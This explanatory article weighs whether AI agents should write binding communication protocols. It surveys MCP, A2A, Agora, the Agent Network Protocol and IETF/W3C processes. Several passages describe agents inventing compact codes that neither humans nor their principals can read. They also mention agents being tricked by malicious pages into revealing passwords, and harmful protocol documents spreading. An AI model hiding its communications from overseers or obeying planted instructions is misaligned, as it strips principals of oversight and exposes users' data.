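# Should autonomous AI agents be allowed to set binding protocols among themselves?

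## What it means for a protocol to bind AI agents

AI agents are computer programs, usually built around a language model, that plan and take actions for someone over many steps. They place orders, write software and book travel, and they increasingly exchange messages with agents from other companies as they work, which requires shared rules. People wrote the rules that most agents follow today, but agents can now write their own, and a rule that two agents write for themselves can end up governing others who had no say in it.

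The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts several agent protocols, gives the example of a manager agent that asks a supplier's agent to source an ingredient. If the ingredient has run out, the supplier's agent may propose a substitute. Suppose the manager agent works for a restaurant chain and the two agents do this every morning for months. Most of each message repeats the last one, so the agents agree to send only an item code, a quantity, a delivery time, and one digit showing whether a substitute is acceptable. The supplier's agent then stops accepting orders in any other format. Every other restaurant that buys from this supplier must now have its agent use the new format or buy elsewhere.

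The months of orders and the new format are invented, but agents do develop codes like this. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents a joint task. One agent could see and treat a sick fictional alien but did not know the remedies. Its partner knew the remedies, which changed from round to round, but could not see the patient. Each character they sent used up one second. Pairs with 2,000 seconds kept using English. Pairs with 150 seconds often switched to a clipped code that a human reader could not follow, provided they also had a channel for discussing earlier rounds. Perplexity measures how badly a model of English predicts a text. It averaged about 320 for pairs with 2,000 seconds and no such channel, and about 1,700 for pairs with 150 seconds and the channel.

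The experimenters then replaced one member of a pair with a newcomer that saw some of the old messages and the actions that went with them, but never the discussions in which the pair had agreed on what the terms meant. Newcomers still learned the code, partly by asking about terms whose meaning they could not work out from their parts. Even weaker models that never invented a code could learn an existing one. The other restaurants are in a similar position, although a newcomer in the experiment had no principal who might object.

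### The terms, and the two main protocols

A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. In the example, the principals are the restaurant chain and the supplier, and they gain or lose from what their agents agree to. A protocol is a set of rules for the form, meaning and order of the messages that programs exchange. The short order format is a very small protocol. Protocols exist so that systems from different makers can work together, which is called interoperability. The commercial reason for wanting this, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), is that common protocols spare businesses from custom-building the connections between their agents.

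Many protocols come from standards bodies, organisations in which people agree on protocols and publish them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains most of the protocols that carry internet traffic. It grew out of the community around ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. Governments have no formal role in the IETF, and its process requires proposals to come with working software. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, quote the engineer David Clark's 1992 creed for the IETF, "rough consensus and running code". The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which Tim Berners-Lee founded in 1994, does similar work for the web. Its member organisations develop specifications called Recommendations, including CSS, the language that sets how a web page looks.

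Other protocols become standard through use, without a decision by a standards body. These are called de facto standards, and the leading agent protocol is one.

That protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. A company that wants agents to search its inventory runs an MCP server, a small program that lists the available tools and takes requests for all of them in one format, so nobody has to write separate code for each pairing of agent and tool. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls MCP the industry standard. Anthropic has an interest in that claim, and download counts don't show how many agents use MCP. However, Bucknall and colleagues, who are outside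 the company, also treat MCP as the predominant agent protocol.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to other agents. An agent publishes a card, a short file that lists what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, hands over a task and follows the task's progress. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, attributes the difference between A2A and MCP to one design assumption, that the other agent is opaque. The delegating agent sees the card and the state of the task, but not the other agent's model, memory or plan. So the restaurant's agent would check its own stockroom through MCP and place its order through A2A.

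### Three senses of "binding"

A protocol is binding if a party loses something by departing from it. People use the word for three different kinds of loss, and can easily slip from one to another mid-argument.

In the technical sense, a protocol binds when software rejects messages that break it. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, every request carries the date of the version it uses, and a server that does not support that version returns an error listing the versions it does support. The client can then retry with a listed version or tell its user that none will work. A rule that was only advice can become binding when software starts to enforce it, as happened with A2A. According to Ghumare, servers running version 0.3 tolerated agents that mixed quick replies with progress updates on a task. In version 1.0, released in March 2026, servers return an error for the same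 mixture.

Such checks have limits. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 agent protocols in *Beyond Message Passing* and found that most do well at delivering messages and specifying their format, but few help much in settling what a message means. In their example, every server accepts a well-formed instruction to book a flight to Springfield, but nothing in the protocol prompts the receiving agent to ask which Springfield. Agents must therefore settle some meanings themselves, even under a protocol that people wrote carefully.

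In the practical sense, a protocol binds when everyone else uses it and anyone who departs from it has no usable alternative. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers are free to deviate from MCP, as they were from TCP/IP, the pair of protocols on which the internet runs. The network effect keeps them using it, because each new adopter gains more from a protocol when more others have adopted it. A single large company can sometimes make a protocol binding in this sense. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei has made A2A the protocol between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and the agents inside apps. An app maker can presumably still publish an app that doesn't use A2A, but Celia will have no standard way to hand tasks to that app's agent.

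A protocol is legally binding when the principals owe each other performance under it, and a principal who breaches it may have to pay compensation. Contract law determines when they owe that performance, regardless of what the software accepts. The question is becoming more relevant to everyday business. The same announcement describes Google Cloud and PayPal extending A2A into shopping, where agents for buyers and merchants handle pricing and order fulfilment, and a separate protocol authorises the payment.

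A protocol can bind in only one of these senses. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists nine agent protocols and projects. A server for the least popular of them can reject malformed messages, but nobody has to use that server. By the late 1980s, researchers could hardly do without TCP/IP, yet it had no way to verify the source address on a packet, so packets with false addresses went through. A protocol would bind only legally if two firms signed a contract to send orders in a certain format, but their software accepted any format and their competitors used a different one. Deviating from the format would then cause no error and cut nobody off, but it would breach the contract.

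Official endorsement does not make a protocol binding in practice either. In the 1980s the European Community, national telephone administrations, IBM and DEC all backed OSI, a rival to TCP/IP that formal international committees were drawing up. Bucknall and colleagues recount that by the early 1990s many of those committees were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP.

The restaurant format becomes technically binding once the supplier's agent refuses orders in any other format. Whether it is binding in practice depends on how many other suppliers there are, and it may not be legally binding on anyone.

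### How much the agents decide

"Setting a protocol" can mean anything from picking an option on a list to making binding rules for strangers. A five-step scale distinguishes these meanings.

| Step | What the agents decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which existing protocol to use | A system offers both an MCP and an A2A interface, and the agent picks one |
| 2 | The settings within a protocol | Version, connection type, plain text or structured data |
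| 3 | How to combine protocols | A2A to delegate, MCP to look up stock, a third protocol to pay |
| 4 | A new protocol for their own use | The codes in *GlossoGen* |
| 5 | A new protocol that outsiders must follow | The order format, once the supplier's agent refuses all others |

People wrote MCP and A2A, so their place on the scale depends on how much they leave open. Within either protocol alone, the open choices are mostly at step two. An A2A card lists the available connection types in order of preference, and the client takes the first one it can use. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also listed negotiation over whether to use text, files or structured data among the protocol's goals. MCP has optional extensions, and if only one side supports an extension, the Model Context Protocol documentation tells that side to fall back to the core protocol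 or reject the request. Not all of this is quite deciding, since A2A's developer kit goes through the list of connection types automatically and need not involve the language model. An agent has more to decide at steps one and three, where it may have to judge whether a job calls for a tool or another agent, and in what order to use them.

*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts nine protocols by how freely agents can vary the structure of their messages. Two protocols allow a single fixed structure. Five, including MCP and A2A, let agents choose from several structures that people defined in advance. The other two, Agora (a research protocol from Oxford) and the Agent Network Protocol, let agents negotiate new structures, which puts the results at step four. The method in *When LLMs Develop Languages* also reaches step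 four, but it does so by having several agents invent compact symbol systems for reasoning, test them, and keep the ones that give correct answers in fewer tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

The taxonomy has no class for step five, and it could hardly have one, because the text of a protocol doesn't determine who has to accept it. The restaurant code was at step four while the supplier's agent also accepted orders in plain English. It moved to step five when the agent stopped accepting them, although the format hadn't changed.

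Agents could also reach step five without writing anything down. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) observes that A2A standardises how agents negotiate but has no rules on whether they negotiate sensibly. More than 150 organisations are adopting it, so the habits of language-model agents could become a de facto standard. This is a warning rather than a finding, but it describes a plausible way for agents to set a rule that no agent or human proposed.

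The scale measures who decides on a protocol, regardless of who drafts it. A draft circulated at the IETF (2026) in May proposes guidelines for disclosing the use of AI in preparing RFCs, the documents in which internet standards appear. If a model drafted a protocol and the IETF's participants debated and adopted it, it would still be a human standard.

### The three answers

Some people think agents should be free to write binding protocols, because agents can fit a rule to the task at hand and replace it when it stops working. Others think that people should set binding protocols through standards bodies and that agents should follow them. A third group would let agents write binding protocols within limits that people set beforehand, such as what a protocol may cover, how long it lasts and who can cancel it.

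Li, Liu and Yuen (2025), in *LLM Agent Communication Protocol (LACP) Requires Urgent Standardization*, lean towards the second answer. They want a single secure protocol modelled on telecommunications, and they blame the current mix of protocols for poor security and interoperability. They are criticizing companies that each build their own protocol, but the criticism would apply more strongly to millions of agents doing the same.

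The three answers may differ little on steps one to three. They start to diverge at step four, where a private code may prevent even the agents' own principals from reading what was agreed, and they differ most at step five.

Whether agents should set binding protocols depends largely on whether anyone can undo a rule after others have built on it. If agents can replace a bad protocol overnight, letting them try carries little risk, but the mistake may persist if other companies' systems depend on it. A few agents might also be able to set a rule for a large group without hearing from the people it shuts out, although taking part in human standards meetings requires time and money too. Human committees have also made security mistakes, such as leaving source addresses unchecked in TCP/IP, so the dispute is over whether agents would do better or repeat the same mistakes faster. When an agreement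 between agents does damage, someone has to answer for it, which is difficult if the principals never saw the rule and could not have read it.

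## The case for letting agents write their own protocols

Agents exchanged messages long before language models existed, but people first had to write down what the terms in those messages meant. Supporters of agent-written protocols argue that language models have made most of this work unnecessary. An agent can now ask another what a term means, agree on a format with it and write the code to handle it. Supporters say this is faster than waiting for a committee and much cheaper than having agents keep writing to each other in English.

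### Why earlier agents depended on human vocabularies

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a research programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, started around 1990. *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) illustrates it with an agent named joe that asks a stock server for the price of IBM shares. One field marks the message as a question, others name the sender and receiver, and a content field holds the question itself. Another field names the vocabulary the question uses, NYSE-TICKS.

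KQML software ignored the content field except to find where it ended. It could deliver joe's question, but the meaning of "price", whether the last trade or the previous day's close, depended on an ontology called NYSE-TICKS, which a person had to write. An ontology is a set of terms, their definitions and the rules that relate them. In *KQML and Intelligent Information Integration*, Finin expected fields such as planning, biology and medicine to each have their own shared ontology.

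The successor to KQML was FIPA-ACL, which Sander and colleagues describe as the first organised effort to standardise communication across the agent community. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, the standards body that developed it, had 56 members in 17 countries by January 2000. FIPA-ACL's messages looked almost the same as KQML's, and it needed ontologies just as much. FIPA (2000) assumed in its specification for an ontology service that two agents who wish to converse already share an ontology. For agents that did not, it proposed a special agent that would look for a common ontology or translate between two. In one of its examples, two databases of aircraft parts use "name" and "nomenclature" for the same thing. The special agent could translate between them if it had a record that the terms matched. FIPA conceded that without such a record, finding a shared ontology or translating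 was "in general very difficult and not always possible to realize".

Neither language became a common standard. Labrou and colleagues reported that after eight years of use, different versions of KQML generally could not work together, and that as of spring 1998 nobody had published a deployed system that used FIPA-ACL. They blamed this partly on research groups, which had little to gain from making their systems compatible, and partly on the lack of a body that could settle on one specification, a role they hoped FIPA would fill. However, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, regard FIPA's standards as a failed attempt, so a standards body evidently wasn't enough.

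This history gives some support to agent-written protocols, but it counts more against writing every vocabulary in advance than against human standards in general. People also wrote MCP and A2A, which have spread widely, though Yuan and colleagues found that they do little to define what messages mean.

Language models allow agents to start communicating without a shared ontology. Bădică and colleagues compare two ways for a buyer's agent to ask a shop's agent the price of item 66A. In FIPA-ACL, the buyer's agent fills in a structured message and labels it a request. With language models, it can write "Find out how much item 66A costs!", and the shop's agent will recognise the request without a label. If a term is unclear, either agent can ask what it means. The comparison also shows the drawbacks of language models. They may respond differently to the same message on different days, they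 cost more to run than ordinary code, and free text gives an attacker more places to hide instructions.

Researchers disagree about how much of the older work still applies. In a W3C mailing-list thread that Moriondo (2025) quotes, Samuele Marro of Oxford argued that ontology-based languages don't suit modern general-purpose agents well. Stefano Mariani, who studies multi-agent systems, complained in the same thread that people were "reinventing the wheel" after more than thirty years of research on coordination.

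### How Agora works

Marro is also the first author of *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa et al., 2024), which introduced Agora, the best-known design for letting agents write protocols. Agora is meant to deal with a trade-off between versatility, efficiency and portability. A versatile means of communication can carry many kinds of message, an efficient one costs little to run, and a portable one takes little human work to adopt.

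Existing methods fall short on at least one of these. An interface for bank data is efficient, and developers can adopt it easily because it uses a small set of well-known concepts, but it can carry only bank data. The Semantic Web, a family of W3C formats for describing things and their relations, can express almost anything, but programmers must equip each agent to handle each ontology. English is versatile and needs no programming, but every message requires a call to a language model, which costs far more than running ordinary code.

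Marro and colleagues therefore let agents keep human-written protocols for very common tasks, use English for rare ones, and write their own protocols for those in between. Agora itself is a meta-protocol, a protocol that agents use to propose, agree on and refer to other protocols.

At first, the restaurant chain's agent and its supplier's agent would order and confirm in English, and both companies would pay for model calls. Once the orders had become routine, the restaurant's agent would check whether the supplier's agent or a shared database already had a suitable protocol document. A protocol document is a plain-text description complete enough for an agent to implement the protocol without further help. Most IETF RFCs would qualify. If the restaurant's agent found nothing suitable, the two agents would negotiate in English and write a new document.

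Each agent could then have its language model write a routine, a small program that produces or reads messages in the agreed format and handles later orders without calling the model. The supplier might write one because it receives hundreds of orders a day. A café that orders once a month might instead let its model compose each message from the document, and the supplier's routine could still read it because the format is the same. If a routine failed, or the restaurant wanted something unusual, the agents would return to English.

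Agora identifies each protocol document by a hash instead of a name assigned by a central registry. The hash is a short string that software computes from the text, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. A message contains the hash, a list of places to download the document, and the body. A receiver that lacks the document downloads it and checks that its hash matches the one in the message, so both agents know they are working from the same text. An empty hash field means the message is in natural language. A receiver that cannot use a protocol replies "rejected".

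Nobody can quietly amend an Agora protocol, because a changed document has a different hash and is therefore a new protocol. Agents that use the old one can keep using it. Agents can also share documents, so two agents that have never met can use a protocol that others negotiated. A bad document could spread the same way, and it is unclear who would withdraw it, since *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes a network with no central authority over storage or retrieval.

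Supporters can reasonably say that these protocols bind agents only lightly. A restaurant whose agent has never seen the short order format can still order in English. But Agora lets the supplier decide whether to accept English orders, and processing them costs the supplier more than running a routine.

### What a negotiated protocol saves

Marro and colleagues first tried Agora on two agents. Alice, which ran on Meta's Llama 3 405B, managed bookings for guided tours in London. Bob, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, provided weather forecasts. Alice asked in English for the forecast for 27 September 2024, and Bob looked it up and replied in English that it would be 11 degrees Celsius with 12 millimetres of rain.

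They then negotiated a protocol in three messages, with no person taking part. Alice proposed that a request contain a date and a location, and that a reply contain the temperature, the precipitation and the weather condition. Bob specified the date as year, month and day, the temperature in Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres, and the condition as "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy". Alice accepted and wrote up the final document.

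Bob's additions are the kind of detail that people once had to put into an ontology. But the agents left gaps. Their document defines the location only as a string of text, so "London" could mean the city in England or the one in Ontario, and the permitted values for the forecast don't include fog. A committee might well have caught both problems, but it would have taken longer than the agents' three-message exchange.

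Negotiating the protocol and writing the two routines cost $0.043 in model calls, while an exchange in English cost $0.020 on average. If the routines cost practically nothing to run, the protocol becomes cheaper on the third use, when the English exchanges would have cost $0.060 in total. After a hundred forecasts, English would have cost $2.00 and the protocol still $0.043. Cheaper models would reduce both costs, so the protocol would still pay for itself after a few uses, but it would save less money.

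Alice and Bob would normally belong to different companies, and the calculation doesn't show how much each would pay. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026) makes this point about Agora and several related results, each of which measures costs for a single payer. A customer that wants only one forecast would pay its share of the negotiation cost and never earn it back, so it has good reason to refuse a protocol that suits Bob.

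The same study collects findings that make the saving less certain. One concerns prompt caching, in which a model provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when the text is used again. Caching has cut the cost of running agents by 41% to 80% when messages follow each other without long gaps. If it did the same for Alice and Bob, an English exchange would cost between $0.004 and $0.012, and the protocol would pay for itself between the fourth and eleventh use, which is still soon for a restaurant that orders every morning.

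Kutschka and Geiger found that compact notations used 8% to 11% more tokens in total than JSON, a common data format, because models misread some messages and had to try again. This is more of a problem for compact codes that language models keep reading than for Agora, which saves money mainly by having ordinary programs handle the exchange instead of models. A program doesn't misread a format that it implements correctly.

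### A network of a hundred agents

Marro and colleagues then built a network of 85 assistants with tasks to complete and 15 servers offering services such as hotel bookings, taxis and food. They mixed three language models and two kinds of database so that the agents would have little in common. The assistants sent 1,000 queries, from simple weather questions to bookings at ski resorts, and a few assistants sent far more than the rest. The Agora network cost $7.67 to run, compared with $36.23 for a network that used only English. The gap grew during the run as agents shared their protocol documents.

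The experimenters, not the agents, decided when to negotiate. After three exchanges with a server on one type of task, an assistant looked for an existing protocol, and after five it started negotiating a new one. After ten English messages from any assistants, a server started negotiating with whichever assistant it was dealing with at the time. Later assistants could then find a protocol already in place that an earlier one had happened to negotiate.

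Negotiation turned out to be a small part of the bill.

| Activity in the Agora network | Share of cost | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in English | 54% | $4.14 |
| Checking whether an existing protocol suits the task | 22% | $1.69 |
| Writing routines | 17% | $1.30 |
| Negotiating new protocols | 6% | $0.46 |

On the W3C list, Moriondo asked Marro how agents would decide between reusing a protocol and writing a new one, and what it would cost if millions of agents kept renegotiating because their terms kept changing. These figures show that checking old protocols cost more than three times as much as negotiating new ones, so deciding whether to reuse one is evidently a real expense. The demonstration can't show the cost of constant renegotiation, because its types of task stayed the same throughout.

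The agents also formed chains of requests that no single agent had full information about. When an assistant ordered food, the restaurant's agent asked a delivery service for a driver, which in turn asked a traffic agent whether the roads were clear. Marro and colleagues call this an emergent protocol, although they had connected the agents by hand. A taxi server, for instance, was given the address of a traffic server and had to work out only what to ask for and how. Agents in separate parts of the network sometimes wrote different protocols for the same job, and the sender then chose which to use.

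Other conditions were also easier than in a real market. Every task took a single round of communication, and some tools were dummies, such as a taxi-booking tool that didn't send a taxi. No agent lied or tried to plant a harmful protocol. The models date from 2024, and current ones would presumably negotiate better and write more reliable code, so cooperative agents can probably do more now than the demonstration showed. The demonstration provides little evidence about agents whose principals want different things.

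### Later tests of Agora

*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared Agora with A2A, the Agent Network Protocol and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), using the same language model and tasks for all four. In one task, a team of agents answered questions about documents. In another, a coordinator passed 1,000 requests to four workers. A third tested recovery by shutting down three of eight agents every two minutes and measuring how well the group still found answers afterwards. The study also checked five security features, such as end-to-end encryption.

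| Protocol | Document tasks completed (average) | Seconds per queued request | Answer-finding kept after failures | Security features, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 9.29 | 9.70 | 99% | 3 |
| ACP | 5.25 | 9.66 | 92% | 3 |
| Agent Network Protocol | 7.28 | 11.36 | 87% | 5 |
| Agora | 6.27 | 13.14 | 81% | 5 |

Agora was the slowest in the queue and lost the most after failures. It did well on security, though partly because Du and colleagues had configured it with strict encryption settings.

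These results are weak evidence on whether agents should write protocols, because the agents had few reasons to write any. In the document task the researchers had fixed the workflow beforehand, and in the queue task each request amounted to running a model once and returning the answer. Du and colleagues attribute Agora's delay to the extra step of selecting a routine, but their measurements make this doubtful. With four workers, Agora's software took about four milliseconds to encode and decode each message, while Agora was almost three and a half seconds slower than ACP. Most of the delay must come from something the four-millisecond figure excludes, such as model calls or network traffic.

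The benchmark does suggest that simple, repetitive work is better served by a lean, human-designed protocol. Agora's designers would probably agree, since they recommend human-written protocols for the most frequent traffic. Their case for agent-written protocols is strongest for jobs that come up too often to handle efficiently in English but are too unusual for anyone to have written a standard.

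### The Agent Network Protocol

*Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a second design, which adds a step that Agora lacks. The system has three layers. The lowest verifies agents' identities and encrypts their messages, and the highest lets agents describe themselves and find each other. Between them is a meta-protocol layer. Chang and colleagues justify this layer by arguing that protocols designed by engineers are expensive, slow to update and hard to adapt to new situations, while conversation in natural language is expensive and error-prone.

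Two agents that use this layer go through five stages:

1. **Request.** One agent describes in natural language what it needs, what it will send and what it expects back, and it suggests one or more protocols.
2. **Negotiation.** The other agent accepts, makes a counterproposal, or refuses if it can't do the job. They continue until they agree or give up.
3. **Code generation.** Each agent writes and installs code for the agreed protocol.
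4. **Joint testing.** The agents agree on test data and use it to debug the protocol and both programs.
5. **Use and reuse.** The agents start real communication and can save the protocol for next time. If their needs change, they negotiate again.

Joint testing is the main addition. In Agora's weather example, the agents went straight from agreement to writing their routines. Suppose the restaurant's program counts tomatoes in kilograms and the supplier's counts them in crates. A trial order would probably reveal the mismatch before a real delivery. But the agents choose the test data themselves, so the test may also miss cases that neither considered during the negotiation.

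Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the process is slow and would be enormously expensive to repeat for every exchange. They want agents to publish the protocols they negotiate so that others can reuse them, but they leave open how to give agents an economic incentive to publish or to settle on the same protocols. The restaurant chain has paid for its share of the negotiation, and if it publishes the result, its competitors can order just as cheaply without having paid anything. The supplier has a better reason to publish, since it saves money with every customer that adopts the format, but it would publish the version that suits it. Agora's demonstration avoided the problem because the experimenters had programmed assistants to submit the protocols they negotiated to a shared database.

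The design also keeps people in charge of some decisions. An agent may look up public information on its own, but a person must approve high-risk actions such as transferring money or disclosing private information. The examples of high-risk actions do not include agreeing to a protocol, so an agent could adopt a new format for payments by itself, even though a person would still have to approve each payment.

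### Cheap translation and closed platforms

Marro and Torr (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that agents could weaken the hold of large platforms over their users, which is a more ambitious reason to let agents write binding rules than saving on model calls. Many online services don't work together because building connections between them is expensive and a dominant platform often doesn't want to make leaving easy. For example, a user who moves to a new social network may lose contacts and old posts.

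Marro and Torr argue that agents change this in two ways. First, they can translate between data formats. Given descriptions of two services, an agent can work out which fields correspond and write code to convert one format into the other. Work that used to take engineers weeks can shrink to a handful of prompts, so small companies can afford connections that only large ones could build before.

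Agents can also use websites designed for people. If a platform offers no interface for programs, an agent can read the page, click the buttons and fill in the forms. On WebArena, a test of such tasks, the best score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%. Marro and Torr conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent can do anything on a computer that a person can, and that platforms will therefore struggle to shut agents out. They call the result "universal interoperability", meaning that any two digital services can exchange data through agents.

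This argument is mainly about platforms, but it also supports agent-written protocols. If translation is easy, a restaurant that has never seen the supplier's format could have its agent write a converter in minutes. That could ease the common worry that thousands of private formats would split the internet into groups that can't communicate with each other. Easy translation might also make it simpler to leave a bad protocol, although that is less clear once many other systems depend on it.

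Marro and Torr acknowledge the risks. A malicious web page can trick an agent into revealing passwords, and people who only monitor an automated system are worse at stepping in when it fails. An agent may also match the wrong fields or drop one, which corrupts data without producing an error. The restaurant's kitchen might then never receive an allergy note.

Marro and Torr are also concerned about technical debt, meaning shortcuts in software that create more work later. Every prompt and conversion rule that an agent writes becomes part of a company's systems, and an update to a model or an outside service can break several of them at once. They suggest labelling each generated connector with its version and how an agent made it, and keeping tested examples of common connections that anyone can copy.

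The legal position is unsettled. Many services forbid automated access in their terms, though enforcement is uneven, and some have started to defend themselves. Cloudflare, which protects websites, leads suspected AI crawlers through a maze of meaningless pages. Services have some reason to worry, since a spam program called Akirabot used OpenAI's models to post messages on more than 80,000 websites. Universal interoperability therefore looks less inevitable than Marro and Torr suggest. An agent may be able to operate any website that a person can, but the owner can still make that slow, unreliable or a breach of contract. Lock-in could also reappear elsewhere, because a company whose agents handle most people's business would gain bargaining power over the services they use.

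Marro and Torr regard these as problems for engineering and governance to solve. They support laws that would force platforms to open up but oppose waiting for them, because they expect the dominant companies to entrench themselves first. They also oppose confining agents to narrow tasks that people have approved, which they think would sacrifice most of the benefit. Their less restrictive alternative is to give each agent a signed list of what it may do, check its actions against the list as it works, and have a way to stop it or reverse what it has done.

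Marro and Torr don't want agents to replace standards bodies, either. A2A and MCP each began inside a single company, and they urge researchers to join groups such as the W3C's community group on agent protocols so that no one firm controls the specifications. They also want agents to be able to translate between A2A, MCP and whatever comes next, in case those groups fail to agree.

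## The case for leaving protocols to human standards bodies

The argument for human standards bodies is mainly about people who must use a protocol but took no part in writing it, so supporters don't have to claim that committees write better specifications than agents do. If a short format for orders has no room for allergy notes, a café should be able to object before the format spreads and find out later why its objection failed. Standards bodies have procedures for both, which two agents negotiating in private lack.

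### How the IETF decides

The IETF has no formal membership, and it doesn't settle technical questions by voting. Anyone can join its mailing lists for free, and people take part as individuals even when an employer pays for their time. Most protocols come from a working group, whose charter limits what it may work on. Someone posts a draft, others criticise it on the list, and the authors revise it, often for years. When the chairs think it is ready, they ask the group for final objections, and then the whole IETF can object. A committee of senior engineers, the Internet Engineering Steering Group, reviews the draft before it becomes an RFC. Anyone who thinks the chairs got a decision wrong can appeal.

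The chairs look for "rough consensus", which Pete Resnick explained in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014). His main point is that a group must address every objection but need not accommodate it. Suppose a working group were standardising the restaurant format and the café complained about the missing allergy notes. The group could decline to add them if, say, a separate message already carried allergy information, but it could not ignore the complaint just because nearly everyone else was happy.

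Resnick argues that a group might lack rough consensus even with a hundred people in favour and five against, if the five have found a flaw that nobody has dealt with. It might also have rough consensus with only five in favour, if the hundred against turned up at the last minute with no new technical argument. Chairs traditionally ask a room to hum for or against a proposal to gauge opinion without a count. Resnick thinks a hum should start a conversation in which the chair can ask the quieter side what is wrong.

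The other half of the IETF's creed, "running code", is less strict than it sounds. The IETF can usually make a protocol a Proposed Standard, the lower of its two levels of standard, before anyone has implemented it. To become an Internet Standard, the protocol needs widespread use and at least two independent implementations that work together.

Nobody has to adopt an IETF standard, but a newcomer has little choice once the standard is binding in practice. Defenders of the IETF process think this is acceptable because the newcomer could have objected and can still read the arguments in the mailing list archive. An Agora protocol document, by contrast, contains what two agents agreed on, but not the alternatives they rejected or their reasons.

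Defenders also cite Mark Nottingham's *The Internet is for End Users* (2020), which he wrote for the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) as RFC 8890. It holds that the IETF should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. By end users he means people, not the companies that run networks or sell software. Two agents have no such duty to outsiders. The restaurant's agent works for the restaurant and the supplier's agent for the supplier, so neither has a reason to protect the café's customers. The IETF's priority is only a principle, though, and engineers have to apply it on behalf of users who seldom take part in the discussions.

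### How the W3C differs

The W3C gives organisations a larger role. Companies, universities and others pay an annual fee to join, and each appoints one representative to a committee that reviews specifications before they become Recommendations. Members' employees do most of the work, along with invited experts. If someone makes a formal objection and won't withdraw it, a council of W3C leaders rules on it and publishes its reasons. The W3C also wants evidence that a specification works before making it a Recommendation, usually two independent implementations.

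The two bodies also have different patent rules. Participants in a W3C working group generally agree to license any patents essential to the standard without charge. The IETF requires less. According to the slides for its July 2026 session on agents, *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), participants had to disclose any patents they knew of that covered a contribution and that they or their employers controlled, or stay out of the discussion. Neither rule applies to agents that write a protocol privately, so a company could adopt their format and later learn that it needs a licence.

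The W3C also has community groups, which are free for anyone to join and need only five supporters to start. In a November 2025 message in the W3C's *public-agentprotocol* list archive (2025), someone asked for one more supporter for a new group on semantic communication between agents. Community groups can publish specifications, but these can become W3C standards only if they go through a working group.

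### The IETF takes up agent communication

The IETF tends to divide a large subject into narrow jobs. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two that concern AI. One working group is designing a way for publishers to state whether AI developers may train on their content, but it does not address enforcement. Another is designing a way for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites. Flanagan found less duplication between the IETF and the W3C than one might expect.

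Communication between agents has been harder to divide up. In January 2026 the supporters of a new working group expected to use A2A as a baseline, according to a proposal that Raggett (2026) forwarded to a W3C mailing list. In March the IETF held a session to sort through overlapping ideas. The IETF's notes, *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (CATALIST)*, list half a dozen presentations on subjects from finding agents to linking them across networks. One participant complained that the organisers had dropped security as a topic, and the chairs encouraged the presenters to raise it. In May Suresh Krishnan of Cisco requested another session, and the history of Krishnan's *Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) shows that the IETF approved it on 11 June.

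That session, held in Vienna on 23 July, was a "Birds of a Feather" meeting, where the IETF finds out whether a subject deserves a working group. The presenters, from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba, wanted a group called agentproto to write two standards: a protocol for managing long interactions between agents, and a framework showing how that protocol would fit with existing ones for identity, permissions and transport.

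The presenters illustrated the need with an assistant that is booking a business trip when the traveller asks it to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. By then the assistant may have handed the two bookings to agents at different companies, and one of them may still be sending a large file. The cancellation has to reach the right agent, arrive without waiting for the file, and leave the flight alone. They argued that HTTP, the web's basic protocol, can't do this because it treats every request as separate. They proposed a session layer that would keep track of the whole interaction and sit underneath MCP and A2A, where both could use it.

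The chairs then asked for shows of hands. The results appear in the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026).

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place for the work? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
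| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a working group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

People could want the group and still reject its scope, as they did, because the question about forming the group asked only for a charter "based on" the draft. Supporters could say yes and expect changes. Some who voted against the scope may have wanted a wider one. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, pointed out that "is it correct" is a different question from "is it complete".

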